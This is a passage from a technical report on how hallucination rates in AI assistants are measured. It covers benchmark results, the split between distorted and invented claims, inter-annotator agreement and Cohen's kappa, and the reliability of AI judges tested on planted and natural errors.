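1. A model extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to it.
2. Another model plans web searches for each claim, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The program fetches the full text of selected sources, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the reference exists as cited and whether it supports the content. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web for itself takes over.

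Either failure counts, so the hallucination rate *H* is

*H* = hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims.

For the coding questions, the judge assesses whole replies instead of individual claims, and flags any reply in which it finds at least one nonexistent package, wrong installation command or misused function. The 30.2% average for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search therefore combines three claim-level rates with one reply-level rate.

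Hallucination rates rose in later turns for legal, research and medical questions, and fell for coding. The researchers attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, models repeated between 3.7% and 20.5% of their wrong first-turn references in later turns. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of 166, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the questions also change from turn to turn. The researchers suggest that coding improved because users' requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. By the same reasoning, follow-up questions on law or medicine may have become harder because they asked for more detail.

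For research questions, the researchers report reference failures and content failures separately. The two overlap, because under the published instructions the legal judge marks the content as failed whenever the reference fails, and the researchers describe the research version as similar. Subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims that cite a sound reference for something it doesn't support, shown in the last column below.

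| Model | All failures | Reference failed | Sound reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

The published content-failure rates are slightly lower than the totals, and subtracting from them instead would lower the last column by at most 1.5 points.

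Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. The share of all claims that had a sound reference but unsupported content halved for Opus 4.5 and barely changed for GPT-5.2-thinking. Among only the claims with a sound reference, the share with unsupported content fell for both models, from about 66% to 49% for GPT and from 74% to 24% for Opus. The share of all claims can hide this improvement because, with fewer bad references, more claims could fail on content alone.

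The gap between the models may partly reflect what they cited. In the study, Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved.

The last column of the table mixes distorted and invented content. One claim cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time, so the claim is distorted. Another claim cited a book by psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping physics students, and included sample questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge found the general advice in the book but not the questions, so it rejected the claim. If the questions are meant to come from the book, they are invented. The human annotators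 accepted the claim, presumably because they took the questions as illustrations of Dweck's advice.

The failed references also include both inventions and distortions. A paper that doesn't exist is an invention, but the judge also failed a real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. Someone would have to read the failed claims to find out how many were distorted.

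In a smaller experiment in the same paper, models answered short questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and some nonexistent. They were more likely to decline to answer when the subject didn't exist, and had more trouble with the obscure real ones. Models may therefore invent details about real paintings more often than they invent paintings.

### An audit of a generated memoir

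Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, examined invented details about her own life. She had used ChatGPT to draft a book of 366 daily entries, each built around an anecdote from her past. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. The models didn't have her records. An AI auditor later compared the main scene of each entry with her memoirs, talks and other documents.

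| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real setting or person, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to connect it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | Asserts something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

In total, 354 entries (96.7%) failed verification. This isn't surprising, since the models had to supply hundreds of anecdotes about a life they knew little about. When Renze repeated the task for 60 of the days under the same conditions with two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither produced a verified scene. With excerpts from her records, GPT-5.4 produced ten.

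These verdicts don't correspond directly to distorted and invented claims. A "weak" scene is usually invented, even if it names a real employer or city. An "unverified" one may be invented, or may have happened without leaving a record. The "contradicted" entries include both types. Some mention Renze's children, but she has none, so those claims are invented, like the poetry evening. Others describe a car accident in adulthood, which Renze lists as an invented event. But her records include a serious accident in her teens, so the claim may be a distorted version of that one.

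One entry claims, "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." The records confirm that she worked at the software company Evernote but not the hours. The original auditor rated the claim "unverified" and two later AI raters rated it "weak", because they disagreed about whether naming the employer counted as a real setting. Renze proposes rating a scene "weak" only if a specific, named and datable thing from the records appears inside it, not only as a backdrop. She devised this rule after seeing the disagreements and didn't apply it to her results. The question about altered versions has a clearer answer here, because the records contain no statement about her weekly hours at Evernote for the claim to alter, so the figure is invented.

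The two raters each checked a sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the original auditor on whether a scene was verified in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases, but on the exact verdict in only 63.3% and 81.7%. Agreement on the simpler question was easy because almost everything failed. The raters differed far more on the share of "weak" scenes, which was 43% for one and 82% for the other. Another rater, who saw only excerpts from the records, put it at 27%. Renze's conclusion that most failures were invented scenes in real settings is therefore less certain than the overall failure rate. The audit also covers only one person's life, and Renze herself ruled on just four points.

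### Whether the distinction is worth its cost

Distorted and invented claims should be counted separately mainly because they need different remedies. A distorted claim misstates information that was in the reference, so a final comparison with the source could catch the mistake. An invented claim may mean that the assistant lacked information and should have searched or admitted that it didn't know. In *HalluHard*, web search nearly eliminated one kind of failure but left much of another, a difference that the total alone would not have shown. Kim and colleagues note that most papers on hallucination still measure a single error rate.

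The mix of error types also varies between subjects. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, fabrications made up 11.1% of the marked errors overall but 28.7% of those in geography. A developer who saw only a combined error rate would miss this difference.

Judges may also miss one type more often than the other. Liu and colleagues tried six judges on HADTest, a test set by Xu and colleagues, and all six were 12 to 18 points better at detecting fabrications than contradictions. Xu and colleagues' own detector often passed wrong facts as correct. If a judge misses more distorted claims than invented ones, an assistant that mostly distorts will look more accurate than it is. However, GPT-4o planted the errors in HADTest, and inventions such as a "chromoflare device" may be unusually easy to spot. On the real answers in FAVABench, Liu and colleagues found no consistent gap.

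The distinction also makes labelling less reliable. *HIVE* (2026), which presents a system for detecting hallucinations, found that people agreed less about the type of error than about whether an answer was correct. It therefore reports types only as a supplementary diagnostic. Xu and colleagues trained one detector to name the type of error and another to decide only whether an answer contained an error. The simpler detector did better on several outside tests.

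Classifying a claim as distorted or invented also doesn't show how harmful the error is. A distorted reopening date could send the user's friend to a closed library, while an invented brass band would be a minor disappointment. Ranking errors by their consequences requires a separate scale.

A different division may also be more useful for finding causes. Kim and colleagues separate wrong answers that a model gives consistently from those that depend on how the user words the prompt, and link each kind to its own remedies. Their method requires asking the same question in several ways, but an evaluator can sort distorted from invented claims using one answer and its reference, so the distorted/invented division is practical for past conversations.

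On balance, distinguishing distorted claims from invented ones is worthwhile when the reference is a supplied document and the goal is to improve the assistant. It is less useful for ranking assistants, because disagreements about how to classify errors could easily be larger than a small difference between assistants. The combined error rate should remain the main result, with a breakdown by type.

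Sorting only the wrong claims also reduces the evaluator's work. If an assistant gets 40 of 1,000 claims wrong, the evaluator has only 40 to sort, and can mark the borderline ones "unclear" instead of forcing a choice. If 22 are distorted, 12 invented and 6 unclear, distorted claims make up 2.2% to 2.8% of the total and invented ones 1.2% to 1.8%. The overall error rate is 4% however the unclear claims are classified.

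## Labelling claims by hand

Even with a clear rule for telling distorted claims from invented ones, two people may label the same claim differently. Evaluators therefore often have two or more people label the same claims, and the evaluators publish how well those people agreed. Good agreement suggests that others could get similar labels by following the rules, though the annotators could still be making the same mistakes.

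### An annotation round

For the library conversation, an annotation round could run like this.

1. Write the rules. Each label needs a definition and examples from both sides of its boundary. "The city council paid for the refurbishment" is distorted, for instance, while "the city council helped to pay for it" is correct.
2. Train the annotators on a small set of claims that the evaluator has already labelled. Discuss every mistake, and rewrite any rule that caused several.
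3. Have two people label the real claims separately, without knowing which assistant made them. Each person gives a reason and quotes the line of the notice they relied on.
4. Adjudicate. A third person rules on every claim that received two different labels.
5. Keep a record of the disagreements, with both original labels, both reasons and the final ruling. The evaluator has to calculate agreement from the original labels, because adjudication removes the differences.

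A strict rule can produce a much higher error rate than a lenient one. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) defined ten types of error in summaries of conversations with an AI assistant. Of 192 summaries, 29.7% failed their lenient rule for omissions by skipping a whole turn of the conversation, and 73.4% failed their strict rule by leaving out at least one detail. They also warn that one error type, treating a speaker's statement as fact, is subjective. For example, a summary might say "The assistant began looking up a recipe" when the conversation shows only that the assistant *said* it was looking. They consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but not in a summary of a bank's conversation with a client.

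Training can take more than one session. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues had two linguistics students write justifications for 50 labels, then used these to design a second round for online crowd workers. Each worker had to pass a 14-question test and complete a pilot round of about 50 tasks, with feedback by email. Only four workers went on to label the 4,000 replies in the main round.

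Software can also catch some labelling mistakes. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had annotators label each sentence and answer smaller questions about it, such as whether it contained a fact and whether the document supported that fact. The software rejected any label that conflicted with those answers. A second annotator then reviewed each sentence. Review helps find mistakes, but a reviewer who can see the first label may defer to it, so measuring agreement still requires two independent sets of labels.

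### Agreement on the claims and on their labels

Annotators can disagree about which claims an answer contains as well as how to label them. Suppose two annotators each split the same ten answers into claims and label each claim. One lists 50 claims, the other lists 48, and 40 claims appear on both lists. They give the same label to 36 of those 40, so their label agreement is 90%. But the two lists contain 58 different claims, and the annotators gave the same label to only 36 of them, or 62%.

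The 18 unmatched claims are probably harder than average, too. Everyone will list a plain statement like "The library reopens on 3 March", but some may miss a presupposition or a detail buried in a long sentence. The students who labelled claims for VISTA reached an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but that score covers only the claims they had matched.

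In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators' agreement on which of 60 sentences contained a claim was 0.80 on a similar scale. When they wrote down the claims, they disagreed mostly over sentences that contained several. They also differed over how much to include in a claim's subject, for example whether the subject was a system called PBAN or a longer description of one version of it.

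Annotators can agree even less about what counts as evidence. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), annotators labelled sentences in 30 scientific papers, and their agreement score was 0.66 for claims and 0.30 for evidence.

An evaluator can measure the two kinds of agreement separately by having both annotators label the same finished list of claims and independently split a sample of other answers into claims.

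### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the percentage of claims that both annotators labelled the same way, is misleading when nearly all claims are correct. Two annotators who marked every claim "correct" without reading any of them would agree 100% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

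"By chance" means that each annotator assigns labels at random, but uses each label as often as they really did. Suppose annotators A and B check 100 claims for distortion.

| | B: distorted | B: not distorted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: distorted | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A: not distorted | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Both labellers mark the same 4 of the 100 claims as distorted and leave the same 88 unmarked, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.92. Each marks 8% of claims as distorted. By chance, both would mark the same claim 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time. Adding these gives a chance agreement, *p*ₑ, of 0.8528, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.46.

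Kappa is low because distorted claims are rare. Chance alone would produce 85% agreement, so the annotators could exceed it by only about 15 points, and with eight disagreements they achieved less than half of that. If each had marked 50 claims as distorted and they had still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

With real labels too, higher agreement can come with a lower kappa. On one of the question sets in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), two annotators agreed on 88% of items and had a kappa of 0.76. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rarely used tag applied, but their kappa was nearly zero.

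*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether this is a flaw. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, as if the annotators had assigned them all at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the cases are alike.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes much less chance agreement when a label is rare, and gives 0.91 for the library example. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1, because kappa fell to 0.000 wherever one annotator had given every item the same label. But AC1 can be too high. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that it can be positive even if the annotators label at random. Two people who each marked a random 8% of claims as distorted would have an expected AC1 of about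 0.83.

*Multi-Label Agreement* also recommends looking at agreement on each label separately. A and B used the "distorted" label 16 times in total, and eight of those labels match (50%). For "not distorted", 176 of 184 labels match (96%). These two percentages are easier to interpret than either coefficient, and the first is more relevant to someone who wants to count errors.

These figures don't show why the annotators disagreed. Perhaps 16 claims were distorted and each annotator, tired or rushed, noticed a random half of them. On average, both would catch the same four, each would catch another four alone, and both would miss the remaining four. Or perhaps four claims were clearly distorted and the eight that only one annotator marked as distorted were borderline. Kappa is 0.46 either way, and each annotator's own count gives an error rate of 8%. But the true rate is 16% in the first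 case and from 4% to 12% in the second, depending on how the borderline claims are settled. The reasons in the record of disagreements can help show which explanation is more likely.

Kappa is also imprecise when it depends on only a few claims. If A and B had agreed on six distorted claims instead of four, while still marking eight each, kappa would have been 0.73.

### Easier and harder tasks

Published scores suggest that annotators agree best when they have a verified answer to compare with. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in two sets of Arabic answers, HalluScore and HalluTruthQA. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a set of labelled replies from real conversations people had with chatbots in 2023. *The Personalization Mirage*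 (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) studies the claims assistants make about their users.

| Source | What the annotators decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues (HalluScore) | Whether an answer is hallucinated | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Alansari and colleagues (HalluTruthQA) | Whether an answer is hallucinated | 0.92 |
| The same answers | The broad type of error | 0.86 |
| The same answers | The detailed type of error | 0.80 |
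| Dziri and colleagues | How far a short text supports a reply | 0.89 for linguists, 0.75 for crowd workers |
| Sun and colleagues | Which of four labels fits a claim about a user | 0.86 |
| Ren and colleagues | Whether a chatbot's reply is hallucinated | 0.59 |

The scores are only roughly comparable because kappa depends on how common each label is. Dziri et al. and Ren et al. also used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

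For HalluScore, two annotators checked answers from 17 models against a verified answer and its supporting evidence. One question was when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered "In 1945". The year is right, but he graduated from the University of Damascus. The verified answer included the university, so the annotators could see at once that the model's answer relied on a false premise. Someone without the verified answer might have checked only the year. The researchers had also removed unclear questions, and the annotators labelled whole answers, so they couldn't disagree about how to split an answer into claims.

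AuthenHallu's annotators also labelled whole replies, but users had asked about almost anything and nobody had prepared verified answers. The definition of a hallucination was also broad, and included replies that didn't match the request. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the chatbot described the drug instead, the reply counted as hallucinated, although every claim in it could be true and other people might call it a refusal or an unhelpful answer. Of the 251 replies labelled as hallucinated, 85 were in this category of conflicts with the user's input.

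Three people labelled the first 200 AuthenHallu conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One person then labelled the other 200 alone. The published hallucination rate of 31.4% therefore depends partly on one person's judgement, in a task where trained annotators often disagreed.

More detailed labels give labellers more boundaries to disagree about, as the falling scores for HalluTruthQA show. Sun and colleagues recorded where such disagreements occurred. They gave assistants three facts about an invented user and asked them to do tasks such as describing the user's home. A claim about the user could be *grounded* in the facts, a *reasonable* inference from them, a *stereotype*, or *fabricated*. One person labelled 400 claims without seeing the labels from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7.

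The person and the judge disagreed on 41 claims, and 29 of these disagreements were between neighbouring labels. The most common confusion, with 13 cases, was between stereotypes and fabrications. For example, one user had mentioned knitting, a rare parrot and playing the piano, and an assistant claimed that the user spent time in coffee houses. The judge called this a stereotype and the person called it fabricated. Asking only whether a claim was acceptable (grounded or reasonable) would have removed 21 of the 41 disagreements.

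The kappa of 0.86 measures agreement between one person and a model, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree. The sample also contained 100 claims for each of the judge's labels, although only about a tenth of all claims were stereotypes. A random sample could give a different kappa.

When labels have a natural order, *weighted* kappa penalises disagreements between adjacent labels less than disagreements between the extremes. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators sorted 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations into fully supported, partially supported and neither. Their kappa was 0.853 without weights and 0.858 with them. The labels "distorted" and "invented" have no such order, so ordinary kappa suits them better.

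### Highlighting the wrong words

Some evaluators ask annotators to highlight the wrong words in the answer itself instead of making a list of claims. In the library example, one person might highlight "2.1", another "£2.1 million" and a third "a £2.1 million refurbishment". All three have found the same error, but a word-by-word comparison would show partial disagreement.

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had forty people correct 150 Chinese answers by rewriting them, using Google or GPT-4o to check facts. A word processor tracked the changes, and the researchers counted every deleted word or symbol as an error. The answers came from a dataset that other annotators had already labelled by highlighting. Average agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original highlighting.

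The size of the gap between the two scores may be unreliable. The two groups used different tools to look up facts, and neither score corrects for chance. The score for highlighting is also surprisingly low, since two people who tossed a coin for each word would average 0.5.

Rewriting may still suit library answers, because the edits also help show the type of error. Annotators working only from the notice could correct the distorted cost, but they would have to delete the invented wing.

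### Expertise, time and fatigue

Checking claims properly is slow. Human annotators for *HalluHard* took ten hours to check about 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim. At that speed, two people labelling 1,000 claims each would need about 167 hours in total.

Fatigue probably makes annotators miss errors more often than it makes them see errors that aren't there. Liu and colleagues note that annotators who highlight text often scan it quickly and overlook small mistakes as their attention fades. Evaluators can keep sessions short and give each annotator the claims in a different order, so that the same claims don't always come last. They can also repeat a few early claims near the end and check whether the labels change.

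Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. Liu and colleagues expected participants with a computing background to find more errors, but those participants deleted about 3,250 words and symbols each, while the others deleted about 4,070. The researchers suggest this is because most of the others had studied humanities, and many questions were about history or art. The others weren't necessarily more accurate, though, since some of the text they deleted may have been correct.

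The choice of annotators can also change the rate. In the study by Dziri and colleagues, linguists found unsupported content in 62.0% of 200 replies, while crowd workers found it in 74.4% of 4,000 replies from the same dataset. The two groups probably applied the rules differently, because a 12-point gap is larger than sampling error would usually produce, even with a sample of only 200.

### Unsupported content in a gold standard

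People wrote those replies, and dialogue researchers had used them as a *gold standard*, the reference answers used to train and score a system. Dziri and colleagues audited three such datasets, including Wizard of Wikipedia, and found that more than 60% of the replies in each contained something that the supplied text didn't support.

Much of this content was harmless, since over half of the hallucinations in each dataset were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, such as the wizard's love of surfing. The linguists applied the rules consistently, with a kappa of 0.89, but someone who doesn't count a remark about a favourite film as an error would still reject many of their labels.

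The audit matters most for automatic scoring. If an evaluator scores replies by their similarity to this gold standard, a reply that contains only what its source supports could score lower than one that includes an invented hobby.

### Real ambiguity

Sometimes both annotators have a good case. Ding and colleagues found two common reasons for this in summaries and gave each its own label.

The first is that a claim may depend on outside knowledge. An article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary said he had won the Masters six times. Anyone who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will call this supported, but others may not. In the library conversation, "taxpayers paid for most of the refurbishment" would raise the same problem, because the notice mentions only the council.

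The second is that a sentence has two readings. One summary said that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

About 9% of the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled depended on outside knowledge. GPT-5, one of the models that wrote the summaries, hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences. With a strong model, how labellers treat the unclear cases that depend on outside knowledge can therefore affect the hallucination rate more than the clear errors do.

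Low agreement between experts can also indicate that the categories are unclear. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how assistants respond when users disagree with them, two experts had a kappa of only 0.54 when labelling what happened to the disputed claim. Agreement between an AI judge and one of the experts was almost the same, at 0.52, which suggests that the distinction is hard to apply.

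Annotators can label ambiguity directly, though not perfectly. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked summary sentences that were too ambiguous to evaluate, and two experts made the final decisions. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous had a kappa of about 0.73.

An adjudicator can use the annotators' reasons to separate ambiguity from mistakes. If one annotator overlooked a line in the notice, the adjudicator corrects the mistaken label. If both relied on the same line and can defend different readings of it, the claim should stay "ambiguous". Suppose an adjudicator reviews the eight claims A and B disputed and finds three distorted, three not distorted and two ambiguous. Adding the four claims that both annotators marked gives an error rate of 7% to 9%.

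If annotators keep having the same dispute, the rules need a new boundary example. The annotators then have to recheck the claims they have already labelled so that every label follows the same rules.

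## Labelling claims with AI judges

Checking 10,000 claims by hand would take one person more than 800 hours at about five minutes per claim, so evaluators often use an AI judge instead. The judge's mistakes affect the published rate, and two judges can produce very different rates from the same answers.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest setup, the judge receives one claim and some evidence, and returns a label. For the library example, it could receive the claim "The refurbishment cost £2.1 million" and the text of the notice, and should return "distorted".

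Like human annotators, the judge also needs rules. *Verifiable by Construction* prints the instructions for a judge that compares medical claims with quotations from clinical guidelines. The judge must use only the quotation as evidence, not outside knowledge. It can use the user's question only to tell which patients a claim is about. If one point in a claim contradicts the quotation, the judge labels the whole claim contradicted. If the quotation doesn't fully support a claim, the judge decides whether the claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds a new one, a distinction close to the one between distorted and invented claims. When the judge can't choose between two labels, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit. This rule alone raises the measured error rate, so evaluators should publish the instructions with the result.

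Some judges search for their own evidence, as SAFE and HalluHard's judge do. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge without search must rely on its memory when the supplied text is incomplete, and may then penalise valid content missing from that memory. But search is unsuitable for checking a report of a single document, because the judge might find support elsewhere for claims that the document doesn't contain, and pass them.

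### Small checkers and general models

A small entailment model, such as MiniCheck, only estimates whether a text supports a statement. It returns a number between 0 and 1, and the evaluator chooses a cut-off, often 0.5. Such models are cheap, but they can't give reasons or follow an instruction such as "count a lost hedge as distorted". A general model such as GPT or Claude can give reasons and follow instructions, but usually costs more. In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text.

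In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested two decision models and a general model on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. They don't name the models, and they sell a system that combines all three. The figures below come from a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Judge | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
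|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The judges have almost the same balanced accuracy but would report different error rates. Suppose an assistant gets 40 of 1,000 claims wrong, a true error rate of 4%. At the rates in the table, model A would flag 27 of the wrong claims and about 101 correct ones, for a measured error rate of 12.8%. The general model would flag 32 wrong claims and about 195 correct ones, for a measured rate of 22.7%.

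Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. The leading systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard in November 2026 all scored about 60% on ExpertQA, which has questions written by specialists, and most scored almost 90% on LFQA, a set of long answers. Errors in the human labels may explain some of the shortfall. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's judgments differed from about 21% of the labels in the benchmark's development set, but doesn't examine which were correct.

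### Two judges on the same Reddit answers

Reddit Answers is a search tool that writes a reply from users' posts and comments. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, took 2,000 claims from its replies and compared each with three sets of comments: those the reply quoted, those it listed as sources without quoting, and the eight most similar comments from the same threads that it hadn't used. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a version of MiniCheck, separately decided whether any of the three sets supported the claim.

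MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. 8.7% of the claims were flagged by both, and 31.1% by at least one. The other figures in the table below can be calculated from these.

| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| MiniCheck: supported | 2.3% | 68.9% |

The judges agreed on 77.6% of claims, but chance would produce most of that agreement, and kappa was only 0.33. Goyal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for the quoted comments alone. For the unused comments it was 0.09, barely better than chance.

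The true rate could fall outside the range from 8.7% to 31.1%, because both judges could make the same mistake. They could both reject a sound claim, perhaps because it sums up several comments and no single one states it, or both accept a bad one. Goyal and colleagues accept that the true rate can't be worked out from these figures. MiniCheck's published balanced accuracy is 77.4%. If it wrongly rejected supported claims as often as it wrongly accepted unsupported ones, it would flag 22.6% of claims even in a set where every claim was supported, so the true rate could be much lower than the 28.8% it flagged.

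An unsupported claim may also still be true, or may be advice, such as telling the user to call their provider.

The comparison between subjects depends less on the choice of judge. Claims about finance had the highest unsupported rate under both judges, at 37.5% and 13.5%. Since the sample was balanced across four subject areas, the other three must average about 26% and 10%. The gap is therefore about 12 points under the first judge and about three under the second, and chance could produce a gap close to three points with about 500 finance claims. Both judges could also have particular trouble with financial claims.

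Some of the tool's claims probably have no support in its sources, and finance is a sensible place to look for them first. The 174 claims that both judges flagged would be good ones to check by hand.

### Planting errors to test a judge

To find out what a judge misses, an evaluator needs texts whose errors are already known. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, made such texts by planting errors in correct ones. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has about 42,000 pairs of original and altered texts in English and Chinese. They first measured which details models get wrong most often, and found high error rates for numbers and dates. They then chose three kinds of change:

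- *Misattribution* gives one thing's properties to another. One altered text had Samsung televisions running webOS, which is LG's system.
- *Numerical deviation* changes a figure or date. A song's 29-week run became 28 weeks.
- *Detail invention* adds something plausible that never happened. The passage about the song also gained a magazine article explaining its success.

The first two produce distorted claims and the third produces invented ones.

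For the Wikipedia passages, software picked out the names, dates and numbers, and one of three large models altered some of them. The changes were meant to be obvious, moderate or subtle, and the model recorded the original wording of each. All three models then scored each altered passage, and the researchers kept it only if every score was high enough. People checked 100 texts in each language and found about 98% of the changes valid.

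Each of the fourteen models tested read a text and had to decide whether it contained an error (detection), quote the wrong words (localisation) and supply the right ones (correction). The main test included no reference document, so the models relied on what they had learned in training. The results below are for English texts based on Wikipedia and question-answering datasets. Localisation is scored by F1.

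| Model | Detection | Localisation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 42.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 25.4% | 15.0% |

Locating the wrong words was much harder than noticing that something was wrong. The correction column overstates how well the models fixed errors overall, because it covers only errors that the model had already located. If we use the localisation score as a rough estimate of the share located, GPT-5.4 located and fixed about 27% of the planted errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 63%.

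The detection score gives half a point for "uncertain", so a model that always gave this answer would score 50%. GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" for about 56% of the texts, and its score implies that it was right on 84% of the others. GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" for only about 16% and was right on 75% of the rest. GPT-5 Mini has the lower score but was more reliable when it gave a verdict, perhaps because it answered "uncertain" on the hard texts.

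Another part of HaluCheck has 500 English passages about things that don't exist, such as the "Kingdom of Virell". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of them, while GPT-5 Mini labelled 93% hallucinated. GPT-5 Mini's higher score may not mean it is the better judge, because this part contains no real subjects, so a judge that rejected every unfamiliar name would get a perfect score.

Web search results improved error detection, localisation and correction for five Qwen3 models on average, though the stronger models gained little. Qiu and colleagues also planted errors in records of AI agents using tools. The best English detection score on these records was 72.4%.

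### From planted errors to natural ones

Planting errors in answers lets researchers count the errors a judge missed and compare judges on one kind of error at a time, but it doesn't show how often a judge will fail on real answers. Belikova and Rykov point out that planted errors reflect the procedure that made them, so a judge can learn to spot the procedure rather than the errors.

HaluCheck shows some signs of this. On average, the models recognised 81.6% of the subtly altered texts but only 76.7% of the moderately altered ones. The subtle texts sometimes had an invented sentence added, which may have made them easier to recognise. Qiu and colleagues also trained two models on the planted errors. Both improved on HaluCheck but did worse on English texts from another benchmark.

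The 14 models' detection scores on HaluCheck closely tracked their scores on 400 texts from collections of natural errors, with correlations of 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. The benchmark therefore seems to rank judges of text fairly well, but for the agent records, the correlation in accuracy was just 0.17. Even a high correlation doesn't show that models catch natural errors as often as planted ones. The ranking could stay the same if every model caught only half as many natural errors as planted ones.

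Natural errors are also much rarer than planted ones. Half of HaluCheck's test is altered, but *HalluPeer* reports that a search of 1,161 real reviews of scientific papers found only 20 hallucinations. A detector trained on planted errors caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector also flagged about 250 reviews without hallucinations, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct.

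A judge may also catch planted errors more easily than an assistant's own. Planted errors can involve any fact, including well-known ones, but an assistant probably errs most often on subjects it knows little about. A judge built on a similar model is likely to have the same gaps in its knowledge.

### The same claims with different evidence

Niwa and colleagues used claims they had extracted from real answers about Japanese rumours, rather than planting errors. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites and recorded the passage that settled it. This cost about $7.50 per claim. Of the 1,738 claims that could be evaluated, 53% were supported, 14% refuted and 32% unsettled.

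Six models then labelled the claims with different amounts of evidence. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing gets 0.31.

| Evidence | Four small open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The deciding passage | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the page | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
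| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The models seem to perform almost equally well when they are given the deciding passage, but they differ when they have to find it among other text. Even the task in the last row is easier than a real search, because the researchers made sure that the extracts included that passage.

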